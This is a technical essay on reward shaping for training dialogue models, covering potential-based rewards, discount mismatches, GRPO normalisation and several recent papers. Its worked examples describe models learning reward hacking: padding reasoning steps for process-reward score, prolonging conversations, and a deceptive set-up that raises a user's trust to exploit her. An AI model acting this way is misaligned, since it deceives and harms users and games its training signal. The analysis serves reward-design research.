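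A potential can score beliefs instead of states. Eck, Soh and colleagues introduced this in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* for planners that look only a few steps ahead. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) uses it for a searcher that follows a smell to its source, and explains that it is safe because a function of the belief alone shifts the Q-values of all actions by the same amount. In a conversation, the transcript determines the belief, so a potential over beliefs is also a potential over transcripts and must pass the same test on totals.

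Eck and colleagues, however, wanted the totals to differ. Their potential has to influence the planner's choice because it makes up for rewards beyond the planner's horizon, so its value at the last planned step is not zero. Grześ notes that the best policy is then guaranteed to stay the same only as the horizon approaches infinity. To keep the guarantee, anyone using this design for dialogue training would need to set the final potential to zero.

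The judge model's estimate of the user's trust need not be accurate, because the trainer adds any error at one turn and deducts it at the next. Slight differences between the judge's repeated scores of the same transcript average out, although they make learning noisier. The problem is more serious if the judge's input includes the assistant's next reply when it re-scores the earlier state, because the deduction then depends on that reply and no longer cancels the amount added earlier.

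Some simulators, such as the one in *EIBench*, keep the user's emotional state as an explicit variable. A trainer could use this variable as the potential even though the model never sees it. If the potential is zero at the end of the conversation, the shaping rewards add up to minus the potential of the user's starting state. The model did not choose that state, so the guarantee still holds.

### A mismatch between discounts

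Suppose a trainer discounts the return but forgets γ in the shaping formula and rewards the plain difference Φ(next) − Φ(now). With Φ_t as the potential after the t-th reply and a zero end potential, the total is

−Φ₀ + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ_t

where the sum runs over the states between the first and the last. The first term is the usual constant. The second is a small level bonus, meaning a per-turn reward equal to the current score of the state and paid again at every turn.

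Suppose rapport is 0.8 after each of the first nine replies in a ten-reply conversation. With γ = 0.95, the extra term is about 0.30. If rapport were 0.4 throughout, it would be about 0.15. With rapport at 0.8 and γ = 0.99, it would be about 0.07. These amounts are small compared with a full level bonus, which would add 0.8 nine times, but they still favour high rapport and long conversations.

The opposite mistake is to keep γ in the shaping formula but add up the rewards without discounting. That leaves −(1 − γ) Σ Φ_t, which penalizes every turn spent in a high-potential state. In the same conversation with γ = 0.95, this term is −0.36, and the model could reduce the penalty by finishing sooner or by letting rapport fall. Setting γ = 1 in both places avoids both problems.

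### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Trainers of language models often penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty, which is subtracted from the reward, is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. It discourages strange behaviour that earns a high reward. It also changes the best policy, which now spreads its probability over many conversations instead of always choosing the one with the highest return.

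If the user's replies are held fixed, the spread has a simple form. Maximising the average return minus the penalty gives each complete conversation c a probability proportional to

p_ref(c) × exp(return(c) / β)

where p_ref is its probability under the reference model. A bonus with the same total for every conversation multiplies all these terms by the same factor, so it changes nothing. But if the totals of two conversations differ by ΔB and the bonus has weight w, it multiplies the odds between them by exp(wΔB/β).

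Suppose training on the base reward alone makes the honest ending ten times as likely as the exploitative one. The trainer then adds a rapport bonus whose total is 0.3 higher for exploitation, with w = 1 and β = 0.1. This multiplies the odds of the exploitative ending relative to the honest one by e³, or about 20, so the exploitative ending becomes about twice as likely as the honest one. With w = 0.1, the factor is only 1.35.

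When users respond unpredictably, the model controls only its own replies. The formula then applies to each reply separately and includes the value of what may follow. If the shaping rewards add up to a constant, that constant still cancels out.

### Training each reply only on its own reward

Under single-turn optimisation, the trainer judges each reply only by its own reward, so the later deduction for leaving a high-potential state never counts against the reply that led into it. Each reply receives a shaping reward of γΦ(next) − Φ(now), but Φ(now) is the same whichever reply the model gives. Shaping therefore affects the choice of reply only through γΦ(next), which acts as a bonus proportional to the next state's potential.

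In the three-state example, an assistant trained on single base rewards guesses, because guessing earns 5 and asking earns 0. With a potential of 6 for a clear need, asking earns 5.4, so the assistant asks. With a potential of 5, asking earns only 4.5, and the assistant guesses again. Asking is best under the full return in all three cases, so shaping can help the assistant here, but only if the potential is right.

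Single-turn optimisation can be seen as the most extreme discount mismatch, because its return uses γ = 0. The matching shaping reward would be −Φ(now), which can't influence any choice.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, tested cases between the two extremes. Their agent has to identify a hidden target. Before answering, it can call tools, each of which has a cost and returns uncertain evidence. The task is small enough to compute the best policy exactly. A verifier rewards each call for the progress it makes, and a credit discount sets how much later progress also counts towards that call.

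With a credit discount of 0, the reward favours the tool with the largest immediate gain, which is sometimes the wrong one. With a discount of 1, the gains add up to the expected outcome plus a constant, so the reward favours the best policy. Wu and colleagues trained models at several values in between and tested them in situations where the short-sighted policy and the best policy differ. The models switched from mostly short-sighted choices to mostly correct ones between 0.5 and 0.7. The last situations in which the reward favoured a wrong choice disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95, and the results hardly changed above that range.

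So a small mismatch can be harmless when the best choice leads by a clear margin. But the 0.95 applies only to this task and the situations Wu and colleagues selected, and the setting has no user to persuade. They did find the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step rewards when they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on verbal descriptions of the tools.

### Rewards compared within a group

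GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any bonus whose total is the same in every conversation. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can enlarge a bonus whose total varies. Suppose four conversations all have a base reward of 1, and their bonuses are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. After normalisation their scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The scores would be the same if the bonuses were a hundred times larger.

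A small weight therefore offers little protection when the conversations in a group have the same base reward. For the bank, this would happen if a suitable account and a bond with an undisclosed charge received the same final score. The rapport bonus would then determine which conversations the model learns to imitate, however small its weight.

Groups of replies to the same transcript behave differently from groups of whole conversations. If the trainer normalises each reply's own potential difference within a group of replies, subtracting the average removes the shared Φ(now) and leaves a comparison of the next states, as in single-turn optimisation. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this kind of comparison in *PGPO*. Their agents do household tasks in a text simulation and shop on a simulated website. They define an observation's potential as the average return over all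 sampled visits to it, and compare actions taken from the same observation by the potential of the state each action leads to.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee policy invariance. They also set the discount in the potential difference separately from the discount in the return. The method can still favor better actions, because its potential estimates future base reward, and an action that leads to a state with a higher estimate is probably better. A rapport score has no such link to the base reward. The method would also need changes for dialogue, since it groups observations only if their text matches exactly. Users seldom send the same message in two conversations, and a group with a single member gives no signal.

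Normalising each turn's rewards separately also breaks the cancellation. Suppose γ is 1 and the shaping rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 at turn 3 and 0.2 at turn 4. Before the trainer subtracts the averages, a gain of 0.4 in potential at turn 3 counts as 4 and a loss of 0.4 at turn 4 counts as −2, so the two add up to 2 instead of cancelling.

Turn-PPO assigns credit using a trained critic, a network that estimates state values, rather than groups. Each reply's credit is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. If the critic were perfect on the shaped task, its value for each state would be the unshaped value minus Φ, so the potentials would cancel and each reply would get the same credit as without shaping. A correct potential-based reward can therefore affect training only while the critic is still inaccurate.

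### Two recent claims of invariance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim that a reward for well-organised reasoning leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Their models write out a line of reasoning before they answer a problem in mathematics or science. A checker gives the answer a base reward r_v of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A trained reward model then rates the reasoning with a score q between 0 and 1, and the full reward is

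r = r_v × (1 − α + αq)

With α = 0.2, the value they use, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. Two correct answers to the same problem, with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, earn 0.98 and 0.90. The base reward treats them as equal, so a policy that always produces the second is optimal for the base reward but not for the full one. The claim as stated is therefore false.

The error is in the potential at the end of the response. Zhang and colleagues define the potential of a partial response as its quality score if the final answer is correct, and zero otherwise. This already departs from the theorem, because a half-written response doesn't determine whether its final answer will be correct. Summing the potential differences leaves the score of the finished response, which they keep as the bonus. Their proof then follows the Bellman argument, which requires the shaped value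 of every state to equal its base value minus its potential. At the end state, the shaped value would have to be the negative of the final score, but it is zero because no reward follows.

A weaker claim does hold. Wu and colleagues show that every policy that is optimal for a per-turn reward is also optimal for the outcome if and only if no wrong action is among the best under that reward. Zhang and colleagues' reward meets this condition wherever the model can reach a correct answer for certain, because every correct answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one. The reward narrows the choice among correct answers, as they intended. Training with it improved their models by up to 3.9 percentage points over training on correctness alone, and this result does not depend on the theorem.

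In a conversation, even the weaker claim can fail, because success also depends on the user. Suppose α = 0.2, and one strategy always succeeds with a quality score of 0.2, while another succeeds 95% of the time with a score of 0.9. The first has an average reward of 0.84 and the second 0.93, so training would favour the less reliable strategy. At this α, the model could lose almost a fifth of its successes and still increase its average reward through higher scores. A smaller α doesn't help in groups where every conversation succeeds, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

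The other claim, from Wu and colleagues, meets the guarantee's requirements. They add potential differences over the full interaction history to a reward for the final outcome. They require the shaping to use the same discount as the return and the potential after the last turn to be zero. The discounted shaping rewards then sum to minus the potential of the opening state. When they distorted the potential in their experiment, the individual rewards changed but the totals did not, and the trained model still behaved most like the best policy.

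Their proof assumes that the outcome reward always arrives at the same turn. If conversations vary in length, a discount factor γ below 1 favours short ones even without shaping. Potential-based shaping preserves that preference, so a trainer who doesn't want it has to set γ to 1.

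## Which per-turn rewards keep the guarantee, and which break it?

Most per-turn rewards in use fail the test on totals, because complete conversations with the same opening earn different total bonuses. Potential differences pass if the potential is zero at the end of the conversation. Trainers can also divide a final score among the turns, which preserves the best policy because the shares add up to that score. A reward that fails the test may still do no harm, depending on its weight and on how users react.

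### Four ways to reward trust

Suppose a judge model scores the user's trust from 0 to 1 after each of three replies, and the user starts at 0.2. In a candid conversation, trust rises to 0.3, 0.5 and then 0.6, and the base reward is 1.0. In the other conversation, the first two replies are a deceptive set-up that raises trust to 0.6 and 0.9, and the third exploits it. Trust then falls to 0.3 if the user notices and stays at 0.9 if she doesn't. The base reward is 0.6 in both cases, because the advice is equally bad for her. (The numbers are invented.)

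With γ = 1, the trainer adds w times the total bonus to the base reward. The candid conversation's base reward is 0.4 higher, so the exploitative conversation earns more total reward when w times its lead in bonus is more than 0.4.

| Per-turn bonus | Total, candid | Total, exploitation noticed | Total, exploitation unnoticed | Exploitation wins if noticed | Exploitation wins if unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
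| Level bonus | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | w above 1.0 | w above 0.4 |
| Gain-only bonus | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | w above 1.33 | w above 1.33 |
| Differences, end potential left in place | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | never | w above 1.33 |
| Differences, zero end potential | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | never | never |

The level bonus does worst because it rewards the high trust at the second turn and then rewards trust again at the third. Even if the user notices, the bonus has already added 1.5 by then, more than the candid conversation earns in total. The gain-only bonus adds 0.4 and 0.3 for the two set-up replies and subtracts nothing when trust falls, so it is the same whether or not the user notices. Plain differences subtract the fall, so exploitation earns less than candour if the user notices. But if she never notices, the model keeps the reward for the whole rise. Setting the end potential to zero cancels that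 reward in every case.

Real users would notice exploitation some of the time. If they notice with probability p, its average lead under plain differences is 0.3 − 0.6p. At p = 0.25 exploitation wins only if w is above 2.67, and at p = 0.5 or higher it never wins. Under the level bonus the lead is 1 − 0.6p, which is positive even if everyone notices. Vigilance therefore protects users only under plain differences. Training also tends to lower p under both designs, because exploitation that goes unnoticed earns more.

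Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, point out that giving a milestone bonus only once prevents repeated collection but can still change which course of action is best. If the trainer gives a bonus of 1 when trust first reaches 0.8, only the exploitative conversation gets it, and that conversation scores higher when w is above 0.4. If the milestone is 0.5 instead, both conversations get the bonus and it doesn't affect the choice between them.

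Such bonuses can still be very useful. Wang, Tang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds, where a task may involve finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. None of these functions carried a guarantee. A common fault was "reward flooding", in which shaping rewards accumulate while the agent fails the task. After the language model revised its functions in response to diagnoses of such faults, the success rate in one of the harder worlds was 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without shaping. Success in these worlds is easy to check, so a designer can find a bad bonus and change it, which is harder in dialogue when a user has been misled without noticing and so can't report it.

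### Ratings added up over the turns

Perhaps the most obvious per-turn reward is a human rating. Trainers fit a reward model to ratings of single replies and pay its score ŝ at every turn:

total = ŝ₁ + γŝ₂ + γ²ŝ₃ + …

The transcript after a reply contains that reply, so this is a level bonus.

Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) used such a reward in *The Bottleneck Simulator* for a system in the 2017 Amazon Alexa Prize, a competition for programs that chat with the public. At each turn the system chose among candidate replies from 22 smaller programs. Crowd workers gave about 200,000 scores to single replies, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and Serban and colleagues trained a reward model to predict them. They then trained the policy in simulated conversations, where it received the predicted score at every turn. The sum of these scores was the whole reward, with no separate final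 score, which is like giving the bonus unlimited weight. If ratings followed trust as in the example, exploitation would earn more reward whether or not the user noticed.

The crowd workers saw at most the last four utterances of a conversation, so they could judge whether a reply fitted what came just before it but could not connect a sales pitch with a misleading remark made ten turns earlier. Serban and colleagues also found that the workers often scored generic replies too highly, and lowered those scores. Such corrections improve the individual scores, but the total still varies with the policy.

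The zero point of the scale also matters unless all conversations have the same length. If every reply earns between 1 and 5, even a very poor extra reply raises the return, and the best policy prolongs the conversation. Subtracting 3 from every score would make the same reply lower the return, so ending early would be better than continuing with poor replies. The simulated rewards in Serban and colleagues' comparison averaged about −0.15 per turn for the best policies, so the scores must have been shifted in some similar way.

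In three experiments, about 3,000 real users rated whole conversations from 1 to 5. The policy averaged 3.15 in the first experiment, clearly ahead of its rivals. In the second, it scored 2.92, while its closest rival, whose reward combined users' own final scores with their mood, scored 3.06. The two were level in the third. Rater scores therefore worked as a reward for small talk, but not reliably better than the rival's reward.

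### A user's annoyance as a veto

The rival policy had a reward based on sentiment. If R is the user's final score and T the number of turns, reply t receives

- 0 if the user's next message is negative
- R/T otherwise

Serban and colleagues call this reward shaping and cite the 1999 paper, but their reward uses no potential and replaces the final score instead of adding to it. With n negative messages, the total is R × (1 − n/T). In the trust example, the candid conversation still scores 1.0 and unnoticed exploitation still scores 0.6, but exploitation that the user notices and resents falls to 0.4. So far, this reward favours candour more than the base reward does.

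Users sometimes dislike honest advice. If a user reacts badly to two of the three candid replies, the total for candour falls to 0.33, and both kinds of exploitation score higher. After only one bad reaction, the total is 0.67, which still keeps candour ahead. A model trained on this reward learns to avoid telling users things they don't want to hear, unless saying them raises the final score enough to make up for the lost reward.

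Serban and colleagues used this reward for single-turn optimisation, so when a user notices the exploitation and gets angry, the third reply receives nothing, but each of the two set-up replies still receives 0.2. Her anger affects those earlier rewards only if it also lowers her final score.

One version replaces R/T with a model's prediction, made at that turn, of the final score. In the first experiment it averaged 2.84, against 2.86 for the version with real scores and 2.86 for a simple set of hand-written rules. These differences are far smaller than the margins of error, so there is no sign that either form of the sentiment reward helped in that experiment.

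An engagement reward, such as a fixed bonus for each further message from the user, adds up to the bonus times the number of messages. It passes the test only if every conversation has the same length. Both conversations in the trust example last three turns, so the bonus would not affect the choice between them. If the set-up kept the user talking for one more turn, a bonus above 0.4 per turn would make exploitation the better policy.

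### Rewards for information gained

An assistant often needs facts that the user has not mentioned, and a trainer can reward it for drawing them out. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, do this with a method called DialogGRPO. They took real requests to a commercial assistant, listed the goals and details in each, and removed some to make the request vague. A simulated user holds the missing facts and reveals one only when the assistant asks a question that matches it. A question that draws out g new facts earns

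α × min(g, cap)

where α sets the size of the reward and the cap stops a single very productive question from dominating the comparison.

Without the cap, this reward is a potential difference, with the number of known facts as the potential. It rewards only gains, but that does no harm here because the assistant can't lose a fact once the user has revealed it, and asking the same question again adds no reward. The total is α times the number of facts recovered, which differs between conversations, so the best policy for the summed reward may ask more questions than the best policy for the final answer alone. To remove that effect, the trainer would have to subtract the total at the end of the conversation.

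The cap makes the total reward depend on how the assistant groups its questions. Suppose the cap is 2. One question that draws out three facts earns 2α, but two questions that draw out two facts and then one earn 3α. If the trainer added up these rewards and subtracted λ for each turn, splitting the question would increase the total whenever α was greater than λ.

DialogGRPO avoids this because it doesn't add them up. It compares alternative questions at the same point in a conversation and scores each by its capped gain plus a lookahead value. The lookahead value is the average quality of the final answer over several sampled continuations, minus λ per turn. The question that draws out three facts and the question that draws out two both earn 2α, and the first scores about λ higher because it saves a turn. A question that draws out nothing new gets the average lookahead value of the alternatives,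 minus λ.

The immediate gain can still make the worse question score higher. A question about two minor details beats a question about what the user is trying to do if α is larger than the gap between their lookahead values. The method still worked well in practice. The trained model asked for missing information on over 88% of vague requests without asking more on complete ones, while existing models did so on fewer than 11% of requests that lacked critical information.

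The model has fewer ways to exploit this bonus than a bonus for trust, because the trainer checks each gain against a known list. In the savings example, both versions of the assistant learn that the customer wants to buy a flat in two years, so both receive the same bonus, which neither rewards nor discourages exploiting her.

### What reasoning research found about summed scores

Researchers who train models to solve mathematics problems have studied level bonuses more closely than anyone in dialogue, because they can check every final answer. They use process reward models, which rate each step in a line of reasoning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added these ratings to a reward for correct answers:

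total = α × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) + correctness

A small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, solved 24.9% of problems on the MATH benchmark before training and 30.6% after training on correctness alone. With the ratings added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and its score fell further with more training.

The model had learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote lines like "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which the reward model scored at 0.98 and 0.93, and then continued with fragments of a word or two. Its return was 146.42, and since each step adds at most 1, the solution must have had at least 147 steps. The reward model scored each early line in isolation, and the lines were harmless, but because the return was the sum of the scores, the model could increase it without limit by adding more of them.

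Some common remedies were not enough. When Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repetition, the padded versions could score higher than the originals even with a fixed penalty per step or with the reward divided by length. Standardising the ratings only delayed the collapse, with accuracy falling from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

They proposed two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each rating and sets anything above zero to zero:

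min(r − η, 0)

An additional step can then never increase the total reward, and a poor one lowers it. Delta rewards each step with its own rating minus the rating of the following step, and gives the last step no reward. The ratings cancel in pairs, so the sum is r₁, the rating of the first step. Gao and colleagues rightly stress that this total has an upper bound, but it is not constant, because the model chooses the first step.

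Delta also affects later steps. The rewards from step k onwards add up to α times r_k plus correctness, so a training algorithm that credits each step with the rewards that follow it favours highly rated steps throughout. In the terms of the section on potentials for single replies, Delta uses −r as the potential of a step and omits the correction a learner needs when choosing. Gao and colleagues gave the ratings a weight of 1 and correctness a weight of 5, so a step rated one point higher can make up for a chance of success that is 20 percentage points lower.

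The trust example shows how far these corrections would carry over to conversation, with trust in place of the ratings:

- Clip with a threshold of 0.5 gives −0.2 for candour, −0.2 for exploitation that the user notices and 0 for exploitation she misses. Exploitation wins only in the last case, with w above 2.
- Delta gives 0.3 for candour and 0.6 for either kind of exploitation, since the first set-up reply already has the higher score. Exploitation wins with w above 1.33 whether or not the user notices.

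Both corrections stop a model from collecting reward by repetition. Delta doesn't address conversations that start by raising trust too fast, and Clip only reduces the problem. The corrections mostly prevented damage. On MATH, Clip alone reached 30.3%, Delta alone 30.7% and the two together 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for correctness alone.

*Stop Summation* (2025) reweights the ratings so that the return from any step is the lowest rating from there to the end, instead of the sum. Adding good steps can't raise this number, and a bad step lowers the return of every step before it. With ordinary summation, the trained model had learned to write only "thinking" steps and never to solve the problem. In the trust example, a fall to 0.3 at the end also sets the return of the second set-up reply to 0.3, which is a larger penalty than a gain-only bonus ever gives that reply. Over the whole conversation,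 the minimum is 0.3 for candour, 0.3 for exploitation if the user notices, and 0.6 if she doesn't. Exploitation again wins only if she doesn't notice, and then only with w above 1.33.

### Paying for progress towards the outcome

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) changes what the score measures, whereas the designs above differ in how they combine scores. Each step's reward is the change in a potential that estimates the chance of a correct final answer. This helps in a search that keeps only the most promising partial solutions. If the search ranks them by value alone, it may keep a step that lowers the chance of success by 5 points from a strong position and drop one that raises it by 20 points from a weak position, because the first still has the higher value.

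To estimate the chance of success, they let a second model, the prover, finish the solution many times from each point. If Q is the prover's success rate after a step, that step earns α times the increase in Q. Adding up the increases gives the final Q minus the initial one, and the final Q is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The complete reward is therefore

(1 + α) × correctness − α × initial success rate

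The end potential here is nonzero, but it leaves only a multiple of the base reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The same would be true in the trust example if the potential predicted the base reward instead of trust and ended at the true value. The candid conversation's lead would then grow from 0.4 to 0.4 × (1 + w), and exploitation would not score higher at any weight.

Setlur and colleagues do not train on this total, however. Their update credits a step with its expected effect on correctness plus α times its own progress, and leaves out the progress of later steps. If they included later progress, the additions would reduce to a multiple of the outcome signal and add no new information. The same reduction occurs if the prover is the model being trained. Leaving out later progress therefore makes the reward informative, but it also gives up the guarantee. Suppose one step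 gives the model a 50% chance of success and another gives it 40%, but the second raises the prover's chance by 30 points more. If α is above a third, training favours the second step, even though it is worse for the model.

The usefulness of these rewards depends heavily on the prover. A prover that can solve the problem from any step registers no progress, and neither does one that always fails. Setlur and colleagues found that the best provers distinguish between the steps the model actually takes and rate them roughly as the model itself would. They also found that a prover weaker than the model can meet this condition. With Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, their rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards and needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier automated process rewards had raised accuracy by 1 to 2%.

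*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) also starts by rewarding differences, but for another reason. Average accuracy after each step is never negative, so using it as the reward can't penalise a useless step. The method instead rewards the change in accuracy from one step to the next. Most steps don't change accuracy and so earn nothing, so the method also looks a few steps ahead and gives earlier steps a reduced share of the next large change. The model learns faster, but one change can now count several times and the rewards no longer cancel.

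Even a reward in the potential-based form can slow learning if the potential is misleading. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, studied rewards for following written instructions in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their reward model compared the agent's behaviour with a sentence and gave some reward for partial matches, such as the right action in the wrong place. This helped a weak learner, but it slowed progress compared with a learner that explored well by itself, because half-right attempts looked like success. They present the reward as potential-based, though their analysis lets partly matching attempts keep a positive total, which would be impossible if the rewards cancelled in full.

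The most discouraging result is from *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), which reports trying many process rewards for logic and linear algebra. The attempts split the reasoning into steps in several ways and scored it using a judge model, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets, and any plausible reward suited only one kind of problem. Progress in a conversation is harder to define than progress in linear algebra, so a general-purpose judge of single turns probably deserves less confidence than the successes in mathematics suggest.

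### Dividing a final score among the turns

Instead of adding anything to the final score, a trainer can wait until the conversation is over and split the score between the replies. This is retrospective attribution. If R is the final score and the weights w₁, w₂, …, w_T add up to 1, reply k receives w_k × R, and with γ = 1 the total is

w₁R + w₂R + … + w_T R = R

Every conversation's return equals its base reward, so the same policy is best under both the per-turn rewards and the base reward. The weights can depend on anything, including the complete transcript.

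In the trust example, an attribution model might divide the candid conversation's 1.0 into 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the exploitative conversation's 0.6 into 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The first set-up reply gets more than the first candid reply, but the totals are still 1.0 and 0.6. A poor attribution can't make exploitation the better policy as long as training compares the conversations by their total rewards.

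If γ is below 1, an early share counts for more than a late one. With γ = 0.7, a score of 0.6 assigned entirely to the first reply counts as 0.6, while a score of 1.0 assigned entirely to the third counts as only 0.49. Multiplying the share of reply k by γ^(T−k) corrects this, because every share then counts as if it had arrived at the end.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, use this kind of division. They train a second language model so that the amount by which it favours a conversation's wording, compared with a fixed reference model, predicts the final score. Adding up this preference over the words of reply k gives a number ρ_k, and the weight is

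w_k = exp(ρ_k / η) / Σ exp(ρ_j / η)

where the sum runs over all the replies. When η is very small, the reply with the highest ρ gets the whole score. When η is very large, every reply gets an equal share. Other versions in their comparison draw the weights at random or ask a judge model for them, as Sotopia-RL does in simulated social tasks.

They also train directly on ρ, without dividing anything. The sum of ρ is the predicted log-odds of a good outcome, which ranks single conversations correctly but may misrank policies whose results vary. They introduced the weights because the sum's scale also drifted during training, even when they measured it on the same conversations.

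They tested both versions on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical consultations with simulated users, and report better results than with a single score for the whole conversation. In one tutoring case, the first reply, which clarified what the student was asking, received the highest reward from the twentieth training step on.

The guarantee covers the total, though, and not all of their updates use the total. With GRPO, and with a similar method that uses the other conversations' average as a baseline, each reply's share is compared only with the shares at the same turn in other conversations. The first set-up reply in the example would then score 0.3 against the first candid reply's 0.2, and training would strengthen it. The version with a critic also credits a reply for later shares, which fixes this case but not every case. Suppose two conversations are the same until the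 last reply. The honest ending scores 1.0, and the attribution gives the last reply a fifth of it, or 0.2. The exploitative ending scores 0.6, and the attribution gives the last reply half, or 0.3. The last reply has no later shares to add, so the exploitative ending gets more credit.

These errors arise when the weights change with the reply being compared. If the third reply always received the same fraction of the score, its share would rise and fall with the score, so training on shares alone would still rank the alternatives correctly. Equal shares meet this condition if all conversations have the same number of turns. When lengths vary, a score of 0.9 gives each reply 0.3 in a three-turn conversation but 0.1 in a nine-turn one, so training on shares favours short conversations. Crediting every reply with the full score avoids these errors, but the trainer is then back to using the single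 final score that dividing it was meant to improve on.

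## What happened when potential-based and other per-turn rewards were compared in dialogue?

A tutoring model adapted better to its students and had better conversations when its per-turn reward was the change in a score rather than the score itself. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared six rewards for learning what kind of user the model is talking to. They describe three of these as potential-based, but the printed formulas leave out γ and the zero end potential, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem. It does show how rewarding the score itself affects a conversation, including a clear case of a model steering its user to raise a score.

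### A teacher that doesn't know its student

In this task, Shani and colleagues had a model teach a topic to a simulated student. Some students prefer hands-on activities and others prefer stories. A student's preference stays fixed throughout the conversation, and the teacher can learn it only from what the student writes.

Wan and colleagues use four language models. They train the first as the teacher, and a second, fixed model plays the student. The third is a reward model that scores the complete conversation to give the base reward. The fourth is a classifier that reads the transcript after each student response and gives a probability for each type of student. These probabilities are the classifier's belief, and the per-turn reward depends on how they change. Wan and colleagues multiply the per-turn reward by 9.0 and add it to the base reward.

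Let b be the probability that the classifier gives to the student's true type. The three difference rewards are

- accuracy difference: b(next) − b(now)
- log-accuracy difference: log b(next) − log b(now)
- entropy difference: H(now) − H(next)

H is the entropy of the belief, which measures uncertainty. It is highest when the classifier assigns both types equal probability and zero when it assigns one type a probability of 1. The other three rewards include plain accuracy, which is a level bonus on b, and plain entropy, which rewards the classifier's current certainty at every turn. The accuracy rewards depend on the true type, which the trainer knows because the student is simulated.

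### Better adaptation, and longer conversations under the level bonus

Wan and colleagues compared two versions of the teacher by showing another language model, Gemini, pairs of conversations, one from each version. Gemini judged which teacher had adapted better to the student's real preference and, separately, which conversation was better overall. The baseline was a teacher trained on the base reward alone, so a teacher trained with an added per-turn reward would win about 50% of the pairs if that reward made no difference.

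On adaptation, the accuracy difference beat the baseline in 75.25% of pairs, the log-accuracy difference in 74% and plain accuracy in 63%. The gap between the two difference rewards is too small to mean much, but both did clearly better than plain accuracy. On conversation quality, the log-accuracy difference beat plain accuracy in 81.25% of pairs, and it also beat the baseline and every other per-turn reward. In general, the difference rewards harmed quality less than the other per-turn rewards did.

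Plain accuracy made conversations longer, as one would expect of a level bonus. Suppose the teacher raises b from 0.6 to 0.9 and it stays there for ten turns. Under the accuracy difference, this rise adds 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 to the return once. Under plain accuracy, it adds 2.7 at each of the ten turns, or 27 in all. Once the classifier has recognised the student, a teacher trained on plain accuracy can keep collecting reward by continuing to talk, even if there is nothing left to teach. Some of the 81.25% may reflect the judge's bias against overly long conversations.

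In a second task, the model acted as a health adviser that asked a simulated user some questions and then recommended an exercise strategy. The base reward depended only on whether the adviser recommended the one strategy that fitted the user's profile. A language model supplied the belief by answering true-or-false questions about the user from the transcript so far. The adviser chose correctly for 54% of users before reinforcement learning, for 68.5% after training on the base reward alone, and for up to 87.5% with a per-turn reward added.

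### What the differences leave in the return

Wan and colleagues state that the difference rewards do not change which policy is optimal, and suggest that they may make that policy easier to learn. They base the claim about optimality on Eck and colleagues' work on potentials over beliefs, but that guarantee also requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode. They make no such claim for the other three rewards.

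With γ = 1, the missing γ makes no difference. The accuracy differences in a conversation then add up to

9 × (b at the end − b at the start)

The teacher cannot control the starting belief, but its replies affect the final one, so training maximises the base reward plus 9 times the classifier's final probability for the true type. A conversation that ends at 0.9 scores higher than one that ends at 0.6 unless the second has a base reward at least 2.7 higher. With the log-accuracy difference, the required lead is 9 × log(0.9/0.6), or about 3.65. Under the theorem, the weight would not affect the best policy, but here the weight of 9 determines how much base reward the teacher should give up to make its student easier to classify.

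If γ is below 1, timing also matters. With γ = 0.95, raising b by 0.4 adds 3.6 to the return if it happens in the first reply, but only about 2.27 if it happens in the tenth. A teacher would then get more reward by asking about learning styles immediately, even if the lesson would go better with an explanation first. Correct shaping doesn't have this effect, because its total is the same no matter when the belief changes.

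Even with these departures from the theorem, a difference reward distorts training much less than a level bonus does. When γ = 1, two conversations that begin and end with the same beliefs receive the same total difference reward, so only the base reward distinguishes them. If most good lessons leave the classifier nearly certain of the student's type, the difference reward hardly affects the choice among those lessons. A plain accuracy reward still favours longer lessons and those in which the classifier becomes certain sooner. This would explain why the difference rewards did less harm to quality, even though the best policy may have changed.

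Setting the potential to zero at the end of the dialogue would remove the leftover term. For the log-accuracy difference, this would raise the last reward, because log b is negative.

### Faster learning or a different best policy?

The tutoring results give some reason to doubt that the difference rewards only sped up learning. The base reward came from a model that did not account for the individual student's preference. According to Wan and colleagues, the baseline teacher settled on a style it called "role-playing video", which was neither of the real learning styles but received a high base reward. They say the accuracy-based rewards resolved problems of this kind.

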